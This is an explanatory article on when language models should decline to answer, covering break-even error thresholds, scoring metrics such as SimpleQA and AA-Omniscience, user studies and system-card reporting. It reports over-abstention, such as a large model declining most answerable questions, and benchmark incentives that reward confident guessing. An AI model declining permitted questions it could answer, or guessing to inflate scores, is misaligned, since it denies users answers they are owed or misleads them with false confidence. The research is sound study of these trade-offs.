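# How often a language model should decline to answer: measuring and setting abstention against accuracy

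## When declining is better than answering

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, will answer almost any question. Some of its answers are false, and these usually read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers call them hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to let the model reply "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. Such a reply is called an abstention.

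A model that declines more often will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. How often it should decline depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and on how well the system can tell its good answers from its bad ones before anyone reads them.

### Abstention, refusal and questions with no answer

Much of the research literature uses "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals of harmful requests, and counts hedged and self-contradictory replies as partial abstention. In the survey's scheme, a system withholds its reply if any one of three scores is too low. The scores measure whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its draft answer, and how well the exchange fits human values.

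The human-values score concerns a separate problem. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may well have the information, whereas a model that abstains has no reliable answer to give. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared abstention and refusal inside three small open models. They recorded each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on answerable and unanswerable questions, extracted the main difference between the two sets, and added it back while the model answered other questions. A Llama model altered this way was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and it replied that history records no such person, although the answer is Cleopatra. When the researchers instead added the difference between activations on harmful and harmless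 prompts, the same model replied that it could not provide information on that. The two behaviours overlap somewhat in the network, and suppressing abstention also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. A developer who edits a model to make it abstain less therefore has reason to test its safety again.

A model may abstain because a question has no answer or because the model doesn't know the answer. A question has no answer if it rests on a false premise, leaves out a necessary detail or asks for something nobody knows. An answerable question has a known correct answer, whether or not the model knows it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, gives an example of an answerable question that a model may be unable to answer. It concerns MD5 hashes, the 32-character strings that a standard formula computes from text. A model may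 have memorised the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web, but without a computing tool it can only guess the hash of "gremlin". OpenAI recommends that the model say so and point the user to the right tool.

Declining is the correct response to a question with no answer, so the only possible mistake is to answer. With an answerable question, the system can either give a wrong answer or decline when it would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention.

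### One hundred questions and a threshold

Suppose a system drafts answers to 100 answerable questions and gives each answer a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The system gives the answers that score at or above a threshold and declines to answer the other questions. In this invented example, the scores take only four values. The last three columns show the results when the threshold is set at the score in that row.

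| Confidence score | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 40% | 5% | 34 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 60% | 10% | 18 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 17.5% | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 100% | 28% | 0 |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. With a threshold of 75%, the system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 10%. It would have answered 18 of the 40 declined questions correctly. Raising the threshold to 90% halves the selective risk, but the system gives up 16 more correct answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which neither coverage nor selective risk measures.

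The scores in the table are calibrated, meaning that stated probability matches observed frequency. Of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The scores also show fairly good discrimination, which is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. If the system halved all its scores, the ranking would stay the same and a lower threshold would select the same answers, but the scores would no longer match the observed frequencies. If it gave every answer a score of 72%, calibration would be perfect, because 72 of the 100 drafts are right, but the system could only answer everything or nothing.

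### The break-even rule

To choose a threshold, someone has to put a price on errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points, where L is the error penalty. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score from giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Declining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever this quantity is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

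p > L / (1 + L).

An error penalty of 1 puts the break-even confidence at 50%, a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Conversely, telling a system to answer only when it is 90% sure implies that one error is as bad as nine correct answers are good.

The results for the 100 questions support this. With L = 3, a threshold of 75% scores 54 − 18 = 36 points, compared with 32 for a threshold of 90%, 24 for 50%, and −12 for answering everything. With L = 9, the best threshold rises to 90%, which scores 20 points compared with 0 for 75%. With L = 1, the best threshold falls to 50%.

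So far declining has been free. If each abstention costs d points, because the user has wasted time or must look elsewhere, the comparison is between p − (1 − p)L and −d, and the system should answer when

p > (L − d) / (1 + L).

With L = 3 and d = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 50%, down from 75% when declining carries no penalty. This is the same threshold as when a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining loses none. Once d reaches L, declining never scores better than answering, because a wrong answer loses no more points than declining does.

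The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject cases it might misclassify, and the resulting tradeoff between its error rate and its rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the formulation that assigns one loss to an error and another to a rejection, so that a system should reject a case whenever the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from rejecting. The points above give the same rule. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 + L points and an abstention loses 1 + d. The expected loss from answering is therefore (1 − p)(1 + L), which equals 1 + d at the threshold already derived.

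Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. In practice a system has to estimate them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate. In the paper's tests on classifying remote-sensing images, a separate threshold for each class worked better.

Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, the system is overconfident about the 20 answers that are right 60% of the time and scores them at 80%. With L = 3 and a threshold of 75%, it now answers 80 questions instead of 60 and earns 24 points instead of 36. An operator who checked the scores against the facts would find that answers scored at 80% are right only 70% of the time. Correcting their score to 70% restores calibration, and the system then declines those questions and earns 32 points. No threshold can recover the other 4 points,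 because the score no longer separates the answers that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 60% of the time.

Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. The models often chose to attempt questions they could not solve. The study also shows that a model can decline at about the right rate and still decline the wrong questions. After training on worked examples of such decisions, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions, and it could solve 81.8% of the set in at least one of five tries. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every question.

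### What each kind of mistake costs

The case for a high error penalty is that people mostly do not check wrong answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)* reports that users often rely on model output without systematically verifying it, and that they tend to trust text containing references even when the references are irrelevant or invented.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests a wrong answer can leave a person worse off than no answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and let participants suspend judgment. Participants with access to the AI almost never did so, whether they had asked for the advice or merely saw it on the screen. They answered more questions than people without the AI but were correct only about a third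 as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors made them more careful, though they still suspended judgment far less often than people without the AI. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiment measures the harm of a wrong answer, not the general benefit of AI help. That harm is the relevant quantity for setting L, and it includes both the added error and the loss of doubt that might have led the person to look further.

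Attaching a warning to a doubtful answer may not stop people from accepting it when it is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)*, a large experiment on ways of displaying a model's uncertainty, found that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole output did lower people's confidence in their own final answers.

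Cautious models can also abstain too much, withholding answers they would have got right. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a benchmark result for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta. On one factual task, it had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it gave, but it declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. Some of these abstentions were presumably justified, because the model would have answered incorrectly.

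The loss from declining depends on what happens next. A student with a search engine loses a minute, while someone with no other source loses the whole value of the answer. If the system can pass the question on, as in the arrangement that Yang and colleagues studied, declining may have a positive value. For example, if the handover is worth half a point after subtracting the cost of the stronger system, then d is −0.5, and with L = 3 the threshold for answering rises from 75% to 87.5%.

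### How people rate declined answers

In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues tested how 599 adults in the United States reacted to abstention. Each participant read 18 questions with AI answers and rated each one on five-point scales. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a correct and an incorrect answer to each question in advance, and they animated the text to look as if a model were typing it. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw 2 among the 18 replies, and two saw 4. Within each pair, one group read only that the AI was unable to answer. The other also read a short reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

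Participants liked correct answers best, wrong answers next and abstentions least. They preferred wrong answers to abstentions even though, on average, they rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. When 2 of the 18 replies were abstentions, average satisfaction with those abstentions was 1.23 out of 5 without a reason and 1.91 with one. With 4 abstentions, giving a reason made no reliable difference (1.24 without, 1.41 with). Even in the most favourable arrangement, 2 abstentions with reasons, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 of the group that always got an answer.

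After the session, participants rated the AI's warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Although participants found some replies annoying, the combined score did not differ reliably among the five groups. The exception was people with a strong desire for definite answers, who rated the system that never declined 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect answers, so the people who most disliked abstention were somewhat worse at noticing the errors it would have prevented.

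Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes declined no more accurate than those of the system that never declined. Half of the answers given were wrong in every group (9 of 18, 8 of 16 or 7 of 14), so abstention left selective risk at 50%, and participants who ignored it as a sign of reliability were correct in this case. The experiment did not test whether people would notice and reward a system whose answers improved when it declined more. Nor did it measure reliance on the answers or continued use. The median session lasted under 17 minutes, and an intention stated at the end of it is weak evidence about what someone will do over months.

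The earlier work that Nahar and colleagues summarise is broadly consistent with these results. Wester and colleagues found that brief denials without a reason frustrated people more than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues found that explanations helped, but users still preferred a system that complied. In another study, people judged a system that withheld predictions in uncertain cases to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always predicted.

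The satisfaction ratings are difficult to use for setting the threshold because they record how a reply feels when it is read and leave out the later harm of having believed something false, which is the main reason for abstaining. If a wrong answer pleases people more than an abstention does, then d is larger than L in the break-even rule, the threshold falls below zero, and the system should never decline. Developers commonly train models on human judgments of which reply is better, and Nahar and colleagues warn that such training can teach a model to guess.

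### The order in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Declining therefore ranks above either kind of wrong answer, the reverse of the order in the satisfaction ratings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to this ranking. The August revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

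The document also discourages declining too readily. For a hard math competition problem, OpenAI's examples class both a confident wrong solution and a reply that merely calls the problem too hard as violations. They class a response as only a minor fault if the model tries several approaches and then admits that it could not solve the problem.

The ranking doesn't set the size of the penalty for an error. OpenAI asks for more caution when a mistake could cause serious financial loss or physical harm, but doesn't specify how much more, and it advises models not to state their uncertainty as a percentage unless asked. If declining scores zero, any error penalty above zero preserves the ranking. Penalties of 0.1 and 99 both do, but they give confidence thresholds for answering of about 9% and 99%.

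## Scores that combine accuracy and abstention

Applying an error penalty requires separate counts of the questions a model answered wrongly and the questions it declined. Most published test results combine the two as questions the model did not get right. Researchers have proposed several scores that separate them, and the choice of score can affect which of two models looks better.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

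Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a test scored by accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model should never abstain if the goal is to maximise this score. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

Under accuracy scoring, some reply always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Abstaining earns 0. The question has a correct answer and the model can give only a finite number of replies, so at least one reply has a probability above zero of being correct. That reply's expected score equals this probability, so it is higher than the score for abstaining. In the terms of the break-even rule, accuracy sets the error penalty L to 0, so the threshold for answering is 0% confidence.

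OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers, while a model that declines would score zero and give none. With a search engine, the model would be unsure on fewer questions, but guessing would still raise its expected score whenever the search failed.

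Kalai and colleagues then reviewed ten widely used benchmarks. Nine of them mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts). The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues infer from its instructions that even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" reply containing false statements. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, so a confident wrong answer may sometimes earn credit.

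The proof shows what maximises the score. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this incentive is a main reason models still hallucinate after training. That claim also assumes that developers train and select models for high scores on these benchmarks. They imagine two models that differ only in that one admits uncertainty and the other guesses. The guesser ranks higher on nearly every leaderboard, so a developer who follows the leaderboards will prefer it. OpenAI says more cautiously that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. Developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI has released models that decline often and lose accuracy as a result.

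### Two models on SimpleQA

One of these is GPT-5-mini, which the *Nature* version of the paper compares with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, on a benchmark called SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how SimpleQA was built. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, each with a single agreed answer. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from older OpenAI models got it wrong, so low scores are expected. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are flawed, for example because the wording is ambiguous or there is more than one right answer.

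GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. The table shows the common measures calculated from these percentages. In the formulas, c, w, n and p are the percentages of all questions that were correct, wrong, declined and partially correct. SimpleQA has no partial category, so p is 0 here. The last column is for an imaginary system that declines every question.

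| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Coverage | c + w | 36.8% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + w) | 43.5% | 21.1% | undefined |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2w + n) | 23.4% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Net score | c − w | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Penalised score with L = 3 | c − 3w | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |
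| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | w / (w + p + n) | 24.8% | 96.7% | 0% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher, but GPT-5-mini does better on every other measure of quality in the table, usually by a wide margin. OpenAI published a similar comparison from the GPT-5 system card, which describes the company's tests of the model. The smaller GPT-5 model with reasoning answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly.

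The net scores in the last column are negative for both models because each gave more wrong answers than right ones. A system that declined every question would score higher than either. If the run covered all 4,326 questions, GPT-5-mini's net score of −4.8 has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is clearly below zero. The negative score reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the model's judgment. On easier questions, the same model, answering and declining in the same way, could have a large positive score. A net score of zero is therefore a useful reference point within one benchmark, but not a general line between reliable and unreliable models.

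Accuracy on attempted questions, which is 1 minus selective risk, has the opposite fault from overall accuracy. A system that answers one question correctly and declines the rest scores 100%, so the measure is informative only when reported with coverage.

The penalised score is the points system behind the break-even rule. Wei and colleagues recommend it as a single number that models cannot game by guessing, if someone is willing to choose a somewhat arbitrary penalty. Exams have long used it, and Kalai and colleagues list earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE and several Indian entrance exams among those that took points off for wrong answers or gave partial credit for blanks.

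### Separating coverage from quality

The penalised score can be rewritten so that the two reasons for a low score become visible. Let t be the break-even confidence. Give a correct answer 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t points and an abstention 0. With c and w as fractions of all questions, the average score is

U = c(1 − t) − wt = c − t(c + w).

The sum c + w is coverage, and c is coverage multiplied by the share of answers that are right, which is 1 − selective risk. Substituting both gives

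U = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

Dividing U by 1 − t gives the penalised score with L = t / (1 − t), expressed as a fraction, so the two scores always rank systems in the same order. At t = 50%, U is half the net score. (The 2025 text of Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at t = 75% as 2 instead of 3.)

The part in brackets is the margin by which the system's accuracy on attempted questions exceeds the required level. Answering more questions at the same accuracy raises the score if the margin is positive and lowers it if the margin is negative. A system with a negative margin would do better to abstain on every question until it can identify its good answers. GPT-5-mini has a positive score for any t below 43.5%, and o4-mini for any t below 21.1%.

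By the same formula, o4-mini scores 0.157 and GPT-5-mini 0.142 at t = 5%, but at t = 10% o4-mini scores 0.109 and GPT-5-mini 0.123. The two models tie at a threshold of about 7.6%, where the error penalty is about 0.08. o4-mini is therefore the better choice for these questions only for someone who thinks twelve wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good. That might be true of someone generating trivia guesses that can be checked instantly.

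Without a stated threshold t, there may be no best model, because a model that abstains often beats one that rarely abstains at high thresholds but loses to it at low ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that existing benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in each question, which is called an open rubric. They tried this on four models. They prefer it to adding more specialised hallucination tests, because a few such tests would have little influence when many others reward guessing.

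### What GPT-5-mini gave up by declining

GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, and the percentages so far don't show how many of those it would have answered correctly. The *Nature* version of the paper gives an estimate from a second run, in which the researchers made the model guess. In that run, it answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and 76.7% wrongly.

When the model had to guess, it gave 5.8 more correct answers per 100 questions than in the first run and 55.9 more wrong ones, so its net score fell from −4.8 to −54.9. Only 9.4% of the additional answers were right, so declining them all was better than answering them all for any threshold above 9.4%, or any error penalty above about 0.1.

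These figures are differences between totals, and the model may have changed some answers between runs, so the 6 extra correct answers need not all come from questions it declined the first time. The average also hides variation within the group. The model may have had a 60% chance of being right on some of the declined questions, and a system that could identify those questions would have gained by answering them even with L = 1.

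In the forced run, where both models answer nearly everything, GPT-5-mini gets 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.6%, so GPT-5-mini appears to know at least as much about these subjects as o4-mini. Its accuracy was lower in the ordinary run, 16.0% against 20.6%, because it declined more. A reader who saw only the ordinary run's accuracy figures would probably have concluded that it knew less.

### The threshold inside the F-score

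Wei and colleagues reported an F-score for each model. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. The harmonic mean is an average that falls closer to the smaller of two numbers. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempted questions right can reach the same F-score with only about 18% of all questions correct.

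The F-score looks like a neutral compromise, but it contains a threshold of its own, and an unusually low one. Write D for the bottom of the fraction, 2c + 2w + n, with c, w and n now standing for numbers of questions. Suppose the model comes to one more question. Declining adds 1 to D and leaves the score at 2c / (D + 1). Answering adds 2 to D and, with probability p of being correct, gives an expected score of 2(c + p) / (D + 2). (Here p is a probability again.) Answering is better when

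p > c / (D + 1),

and the right-hand side is half the F-score the model would have if it declined. With GPT-5-mini's F-score of 23.4%, an additional guess pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds about 11.7%.

The threshold is half the F-score, so it can't exceed 50%. Wei and colleagues prove a special case, that a guess with an even chance of being right always improves the expected score, and they credit Kalai with pointing out the problem. The general formula shows that the metric encourages guessing most for models with the lowest F-scores. Even so, forcing GPT-5-mini to answer lowered its F-score from 23.4% to 22.0%, because only 9.4% of the additional answers were right, below the 11.7% threshold.

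The low threshold affected the rankings in the original SimpleQA tests. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%, but Claude had the higher net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong), −7.2 to −22.6. All eight models tested in 2024 had negative net scores because each got fewer than half of its attempted questions right.

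### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the best-known current leaderboard that counts abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models answer without tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly.

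The main result is a net score from −100 to 100. Only 3 of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, so a system that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the high rank of a system that never answers as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point. The break-even confidence would then fall from 50% to 33%, and a model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0.

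The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially correctly. This differs from the share of answers that are false, which is what most readers would take the term to mean.

This hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gives 30 wrong answers, but now only 40 questions lack a correct answer, so the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%. Its selective risk falls from 43% (30/70) to 33% (30/90).

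A model can also have a low hallucination rate even though most of its answers are wrong. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, the small model Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of questions right and 19.6% wrong, and declined 75.3%. By the AA-Omniscience formula, its hallucination rate would be about 21%, against 98% for GPT-4o. Yet 79% of the answers Haiku did give were wrong, compared with about 61% for GPT-4o. An answer from GPT-4o is therefore more likely to be right, but GPT-4o gives about three times as many wrong answers per 100 questions.

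Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models but doesn't give the formula. It says a lower rate implies that the model knows more or is better at recognising its uncertainty. A model would also lower its rate by declining more often, even if it were no better at judging when to decline.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. An article by Live in the Future divides GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The 86% applies only to the remaining 43% of questions, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, and the correct ratio is about 0.65.

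### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The top score on the first version was 4.8, so the best models have improved a great deal even though the questions are now harder.

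The two published figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67 = 12). It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, though rounding in the published figures means the rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable 5.2 leads on net score even though it gives wrong answers to more than half the questions it doesn't get right. Its net score is high mainly because there are few such questions.

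Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has 8%. A model's rate is an upper limit on the share of all questions it answers wrongly, but it doesn't measure how many the model answers correctly. A model with an 8% rate and 5% accuracy, for example, would answer 7.6% of questions wrongly and 5% correctly, so most of its answers would be false.

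The leaderboard gives a rough upper limit on accuracy for the Gemini models. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Gemini 4 Carbon can have scored at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that implies an accuracy of no more than about 65%. At that accuracy, it would answer 1.4% of the questions wrongly, and it would overtake Fable 5.2 if the penalty for an error were more than about 1.3 times the credit for a correct answer. That weighting might suit a hospital but not a quiz player. If Gemini 4 Carbon's actual accuracy is lower, the penalty would have to be higher for it to overtake Fable 5.2.

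Fable 5.2's entry also carries the label "Default Fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5, reports that when Anthropic's safety system flagged a prompt sent through the API, Fable 5 refused it, and the tester could either count a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.2's fallback works the same way, some of its answers may come from another model. Without a fallback, a grader with no category for safety refusals would record them as abstentions, although they show nothing about what the model knows.

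### Giving points for declining

Some benchmarks award points for an abstention and take none away for an error. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for a short overview of a person, place or other subject, including three specific facts. Each correct fact earns 1 point, up to 3. An abstention earns 1 point, and a reply that describes the wrong subject earns none.

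A model should therefore decline when its expected number of correct facts, out of three, is below one. The break-even confidence is one third, the same as with an error penalty of 0.5. A system that declined every question would earn 33.3% of the available points before the benchmark's adjustment for question difficulty. Six of the 25 models scored less than that. One of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, scored 29.45%. It declined 55.93% of the questions, so nearly 19 percentage points of its score came from abstentions.

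The benchmark's separate rate for replies about the wrong subject excludes abstentions. GPT-5-mini has the lowest rate, 7.69%, but it declined 49.67% of the questions. GPT-5 has a slightly higher rate, 8.20%, but declined only 10.07%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5-mini describes the wrong subject about 4 times and GPT-5 about 7 times, but GPT-5 attempts about 40 more questions. Robertson and colleagues warn that declining half the questions severely limits a model's usefulness, and they recommend that a model tell the user where to find the information when it abstains.

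The term "hallucination rate" has at least two meanings in current benchmarks. AA-Omniscience includes abstentions in the denominator, while KGHaluBench excludes them. A single SimpleQA run by GPT-5-mini would have a hallucination rate of 24.8% with the AA-Omniscience denominator and 56.5% with abstentions excluded.

### How graders treat hedged and partial replies

All these scores require someone to decide whether a reply is an answer. "I don't know" is easy to classify, but many replies give an answer but express doubt, or answer only part of the question.

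Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, a reply that names Barack Obama's daughters correctly counts as correct even if it is hedged. A reply that offers several possible pairs of names, one of them right, counts as incorrect because it includes false information. A reply that gives only one daughter's name is also incorrect, unless it expresses uncertainty about the other, in which case it counts as not attempted. If the correct answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the automatic grader on only two.

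AA-Omniscience grades hedged guesses more leniently than SimpleQA. One of its grading examples asks who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model states that it doesn't know but names two people it could have been, one of whom is correct. Jackson and colleagues instruct the grader to record this as not attempted. SimpleQA's rules count a reply with a wrong alternative as incorrect, so the same reply can lose a point there but not on AA-Omniscience.

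AA-Omniscience also has a category for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the correct value is 24.8. These answers count as zero in the net score but are included in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by rounding figures it is unsure of. Some items still require full precision. If the answer is software version 1.5.0, the grader marks "1.5" as wrong.

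Researchers who reuse a benchmark may change its grader. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, uses shorter grading instructions for SimpleQA. Its instructions count incomplete answers as incorrect and expressions of uncertainty as not attempted. A reply that names one of Obama's daughters and admits ignorance of the other could therefore move from not attempted to incorrect, and a correct reply with a hedge could be graded as not attempted and lose its point.

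A few such replies can reverse a conclusion. If a more lenient grader moved 5 of every 100 GPT-5-mini replies from wrong to declined, the model's net score on SimpleQA would rise from −4.8 to 0.2, going from clearly worse than declining everything to slightly better. Long replies are even harder to classify. On KGHaluBench, the automatic check for whether a reply describes the right subject matched human judgments 79.19% of the time, and the check of individual facts matched them 87.74%.

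Grading answers in three categories loses information even if the grader makes no mistakes. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but SimpleQA gives both the same mark. Kalai and colleagues concede that their own scheme doesn't make this distinction either and ignores how serious an error is, but they defend it as an improvement on two categories.

### What system cards report

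Developers publish many of these results in system cards. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview without web search on three factual benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Anthropic graded replies as correct, incorrect or uncertain and treated net score as the key measure. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got the remaining 27.0% wrong, for a net score of 33.1 and a selective risk of 31%.

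With the three percentages, a reader can calculate the score for any error penalty L. At L = 3, for example, Mythos Preview would score 60.1 − 81.0 = −20.9, which is worse than if it had declined every question. A reader couldn't work this out from the net score of 33.1 alone, because a model with 35% correct and 2% wrong would have almost the same net score but would score 29 at L = 3.

A later document from Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5. The newer model abstains less on factual questions, gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. The added wrong answers must therefore slightly outnumber the added correct ones, which makes the change nearly neutral at L = 1. It is a clear loss for a user who considers an error three times as bad as a correct answer is good, but may be a gain for a user who can easily check answers. Because Anthropic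 describes the direction of the changes in abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers, readers can see that the model's behaviour changed even though its net score hardly did.

Many developers don't report this much detail. Stanford HAI compared what developers reported for seven prominent models. Nearly all gave results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but most entries were empty for safety and responsibility benchmarks, among which HAI includes SimpleQA. Developers also run internal tests that they don't publish in a comparable form, so some may have measured abstention even where the entries are empty.

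### The minimum a report should contain

A report that lets readers apply their own error penalty needs only a few items:

- The number of questions and the percentages answered correctly, answered wrongly, answered partially and declined. Every measure in the SimpleQA table follows from these.
- The version of the benchmark and the exact prompt, including whether it invited the model to decline or stated a penalty.
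- The grading rules for hedged and incomplete replies, the model that applied them, and how often it agreed with people.
- The number of safety refusals and of answers supplied by a fallback model, counted separately from abstentions.
- The result of a second run in which the model has to answer, so that readers can estimate over-abstention.
- The penalised score for at least one penalty chosen to suit the intended use, next to the zero that a system would earn by declining everything.

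## Measuring performance at every threshold

The percentages in a benchmark report describe a system at one abstention threshold. At another threshold, the same system would answer a different share of the questions and get a different share of its answers wrong.

Two systems that answer different shares of the questions therefore can't be ranked by selective risk alone. On SimpleQA, 56.5% of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, compared with 78.9% of o4-mini's, but GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and o4-mini answered 97.4%. Suppose o4-mini also answered only 36.8% of the questions, keeping the answers with the highest confidence scores. Its selective risk could be as low as 44%, which is below GPT-5-mini's, if all its correct answers scored highest, or as high as 100% if its wrong answers did. The published percentages aren't enough to work out where in this range it would fall.

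A fair comparison holds coverage equal. A risk-coverage curve makes this possible at every coverage level.

### Ten answers in order of confidence

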